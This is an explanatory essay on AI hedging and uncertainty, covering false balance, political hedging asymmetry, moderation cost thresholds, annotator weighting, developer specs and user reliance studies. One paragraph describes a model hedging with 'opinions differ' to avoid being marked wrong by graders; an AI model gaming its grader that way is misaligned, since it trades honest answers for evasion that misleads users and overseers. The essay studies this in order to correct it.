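Hedging can also make a settled matter look open. If 97% of people accept a well-established fact and 3% reject it, a stock caveat like "opinions differ" is true but misleading because it leaves out the proportions. Reporting the vote shares avoids this problem, since a 97/3 split looks nothing like a 60/40 one.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would retreat into false balance on scientific questions when the user sounded sceptical. None did, and Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is less encouraging, reporting that language models respond to factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. Neither result shows how training that rewards hedging would affect a model. Such training could well add caveats in the wrong places.

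On political questions, the amount of hedging can favour one side. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. On average, every model hedged more when writing for the "con" side than for the "pro" side, by a mean of 0.43 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The gap appeared in all 16 languages. A reader who saw only one of these answers might mistake its caveats for neutrality.

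Models' hedging may also depend more on how sensitive a topic is than on how divided opinion is. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for yes-or-no answers, and they nearly always complied, except on abortion and LGBT rights, where they tended to give a more balanced answer instead of a direct one. That may be sensible for those two topics, but it doesn't show that the models can recognise contested questions in general.

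A model can also hedge to avoid being marked wrong, since graders can rarely refute "opinions differ". Developers can address this by asking for hedges that could turn out to be false. For example, they can check "About 60% of readers would object" by asking 100 readers. If 95 of them object, the model was off by 35 percentage points and should lose credit. This penalizes evasion without requiring the model to claim that everyone agrees.

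### When someone has to decide

Moderators often need an action, however divided the public is. A probability can still help them choose one, provided that they know the costs of each mistake. Suppose a website values open debate. It counts a cost of 1 for each reader who sees a comment and finds it offensive, and a cost of 2 for each reader who would not have been offended but loses the comment because the site removed it. If a share p of readers would be offended, leaving the comment up costs p per reader and removing it costs 2(1 − p). Removal is cheaper only if p is above two-thirds. In general, the threshold is

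cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of leaving an offensive comment up).

The site could also hide the comment behind a warning that readers can click through. Say this causes a loss of 0.3 for every reader, offended or not. The table gives the total loss for 100 readers, first using the true share for the 60/40 comment, and then using the 98% that a well-trained model would state if the majority vote of 100 annotators set the answer key.

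| Share of readers offended, according to the model | Leave it up | Remove it | Add a warning | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 80 | 30 | Add a warning |
| 98% | 98 | 4 | 30 | Remove it |

A site that reads the 98% as the share of readers who object will remove the comment, expecting a loss of 4. The actual loss is 80, because 40 of the 100 readers can no longer see a comment they didn't object to. When 60% of readers object, leaving the comment up is better than removing it, even if the site can't add a warning. The 98% is right as a forecast of the majority vote, but the site needed to know what share of readers object.

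The same overconfidence would do no harm if the errors were weighed differently. If a children's website can't use warnings and considers leaving up an offensive comment five times worse than wrongly removing an acceptable one, its threshold for removal is a one-sixth probability that the comment is offensive. It should remove the comment at either 60% or 98%, so a plain "remove" is just as useful to the moderator as a probability. Overconfidence changes the action only when the accurate and inflated probabilities fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

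The same reasoning applies when a nurse has to decide which patients need an urgent check. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary check, a check is worth making when the risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A model that estimates a 10% risk and reports only its most likely verdict, "not a heart attack", will be right nine times out of ten, but it will also lead the nurse to skip a check that was worth making.

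A system can give a verdict and still hedge by recommending an action and reporting the disagreement behind it: "Add a warning; about 60% of readers would find this offensive." The kind of doubt affects which actions make sense. If a model assigns only a 60% probability that a comment breaks a written rule, a reviewer who knows the rule can settle the matter. But when the public is known to be split 60/40 on whether a comment is offensive, another reviewer mostly adds another opinion, and a warning that lets readers choose whether to view the comment may work better.

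Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that uses inconsistency in a similar way. The model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the policy's writers, who may need to clarify it. Routine cases still get a quick decision.

### Whose disagreement counts?

A developer can change the 60/40 split by hiring different annotators. Take the earlier case in which 90% of one group and 30% of another find a comment offensive. If the first group makes up a share w of the annotators, the overall share who find it offensive is

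0.3 + 0.6w.

With equal numbers from each group, 60% of annotators call the comment offensive. If the first group supplies only a tenth of the annotators, the share falls to 36% and the majority key changes to "not offensive", although nobody has changed their mind. The debate website, with its two-thirds threshold and no warning option, would remove the comment only if the first group made up more than 61% of annotators.

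Training on the full spread of votes can still hide who disagrees. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the annotators, and all of its members find a comment offensive while nobody else does. The soft label is 10% "offensive", the same as for a comment that offends one person in ten from every group. The soft label keeps the minority's votes, which a majority key would erase, but it hides that the comment offends an entire community, which could be what a moderator needs to know.

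Which population is right depends on the purpose. A website predicting complaints should match its own readers. A site trying to protect the people a post attacks has reason to report their judgements separately, or to give more weight to errors that offend them. Setting an explicit weight is more transparent than quietly hiring more annotators from one group, because others can see and dispute it. Reporting separate figures, such as "90% of one group, 30% of the other", also lets whoever uses the model choose the weights. Each group needs enough annotators, however, because with only ten, the standard error of its share can be as high as 16 percentage points.

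*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes choosing the answer with the highest equal approval from the two sides of a political question, so that the larger side can't outvote the smaller one. In a large experiment, people rated AI responses on statements such as "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response includes my view". Balanced responses scored above 0.60 on average with both sides, while one-sided responses did best with their own side. For every model tested except Grok, the more liberal side rated the default answers higher than the other side did.

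Seeking an answer that both sides approve of suits political questions better than factual ones, because both sides can approve of a false statement. Someone also has to decide which two sides count. A view that neither side holds could disappear from the "balanced" answer, just as it would under a majority vote.

### What developers ask of their models

Leading developers draw some of the same distinctions in the rules they publish for their models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", which is close to the lesson of the moderation example. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the models should generally give context without taking a stance, but they should plainly call slavery wrong. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality or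 excessive qualifications" where there is no real dispute, such as over whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, where the right answer is yes.

The document also ranks answers in the same order as the ideal ranking for reward models, with "no answer" in the middle, so it gives equally little guidance on the 60/40 comment. A separate rule is more useful there because it distinguishes disagreement from ignorance. It says that when a user asks for an opinion, the model should present its answer as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty". By default, models should also avoid putting percentages on their own uncertainty, but this need not rule out "about 60% of readers would object", because that percentage describes readers rather than the model's doubt.

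OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another revision in August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Some of the 2025 wording may therefore have changed.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Anthropic's model, Claude, to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". They also ask it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, but they count "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. By that standard, a model can honestly say "opinions differ" if it believes people are divided, but not to dodge a question it could answer. When people are divided, a rough estimate of how many hold each view would tell the user more.

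Published rules also describe the behavior a developer wants, which training may not achieve. OpenAI tested how well its models followed its Model Spec and found compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover every kind of rule, so they don't show how well either model handles disputed topics.

### How people act on hedged answers

Even an accurate hedge helps only if people use it well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people rely too much on confident answers in other languages, not only in English. Making every answer sound less certain would reduce trust in both right and wrong answers.

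The most informative experiment on this point is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The researchers used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI, which sees different parts of the puzzle, picks one and places it. They asked 210 people to judge from the AI's messages whether it had chosen the intended piece. When people saw the original messages but not the AI's board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones.

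That is close to a best case, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. They also placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, but this was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55% of the time, when chance would be 50%. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The participants judged recorded moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a live conversation would have cleared up the mistakes.

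Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain. An explanation of why the AI was uncertain made no measurable difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

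Showing alternatives also has limits. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers to 122 low-confidence questions. This made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the other 76. People can compare two answers, but they still need a way to tell which is better.

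These experiments mostly concern an AI's uncertainty about questions with right answers. The closest test of showing disagreement itself is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which people judged prices with advice from an AI system that assessed images and written attributes separately. Showing both assessments made people follow the advice more often when the two assessments agreed but had no effect when the assessments disagreed, even though the disagreement contained useful information about the AI's errors. One possible reason is that the interface showed the conflict without explaining what it meant. A statement like "About 60% of readers would find this offensive" does explain what the disagreement means, but these experiments didn't test whether people would act on it more sensibly.

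Users may like balanced answers without changing their views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 4.56 for one that opposed their views. Yet 12 of the participants who used the balanced chatbot (63%) described its answers as reinforcing the views they already held.
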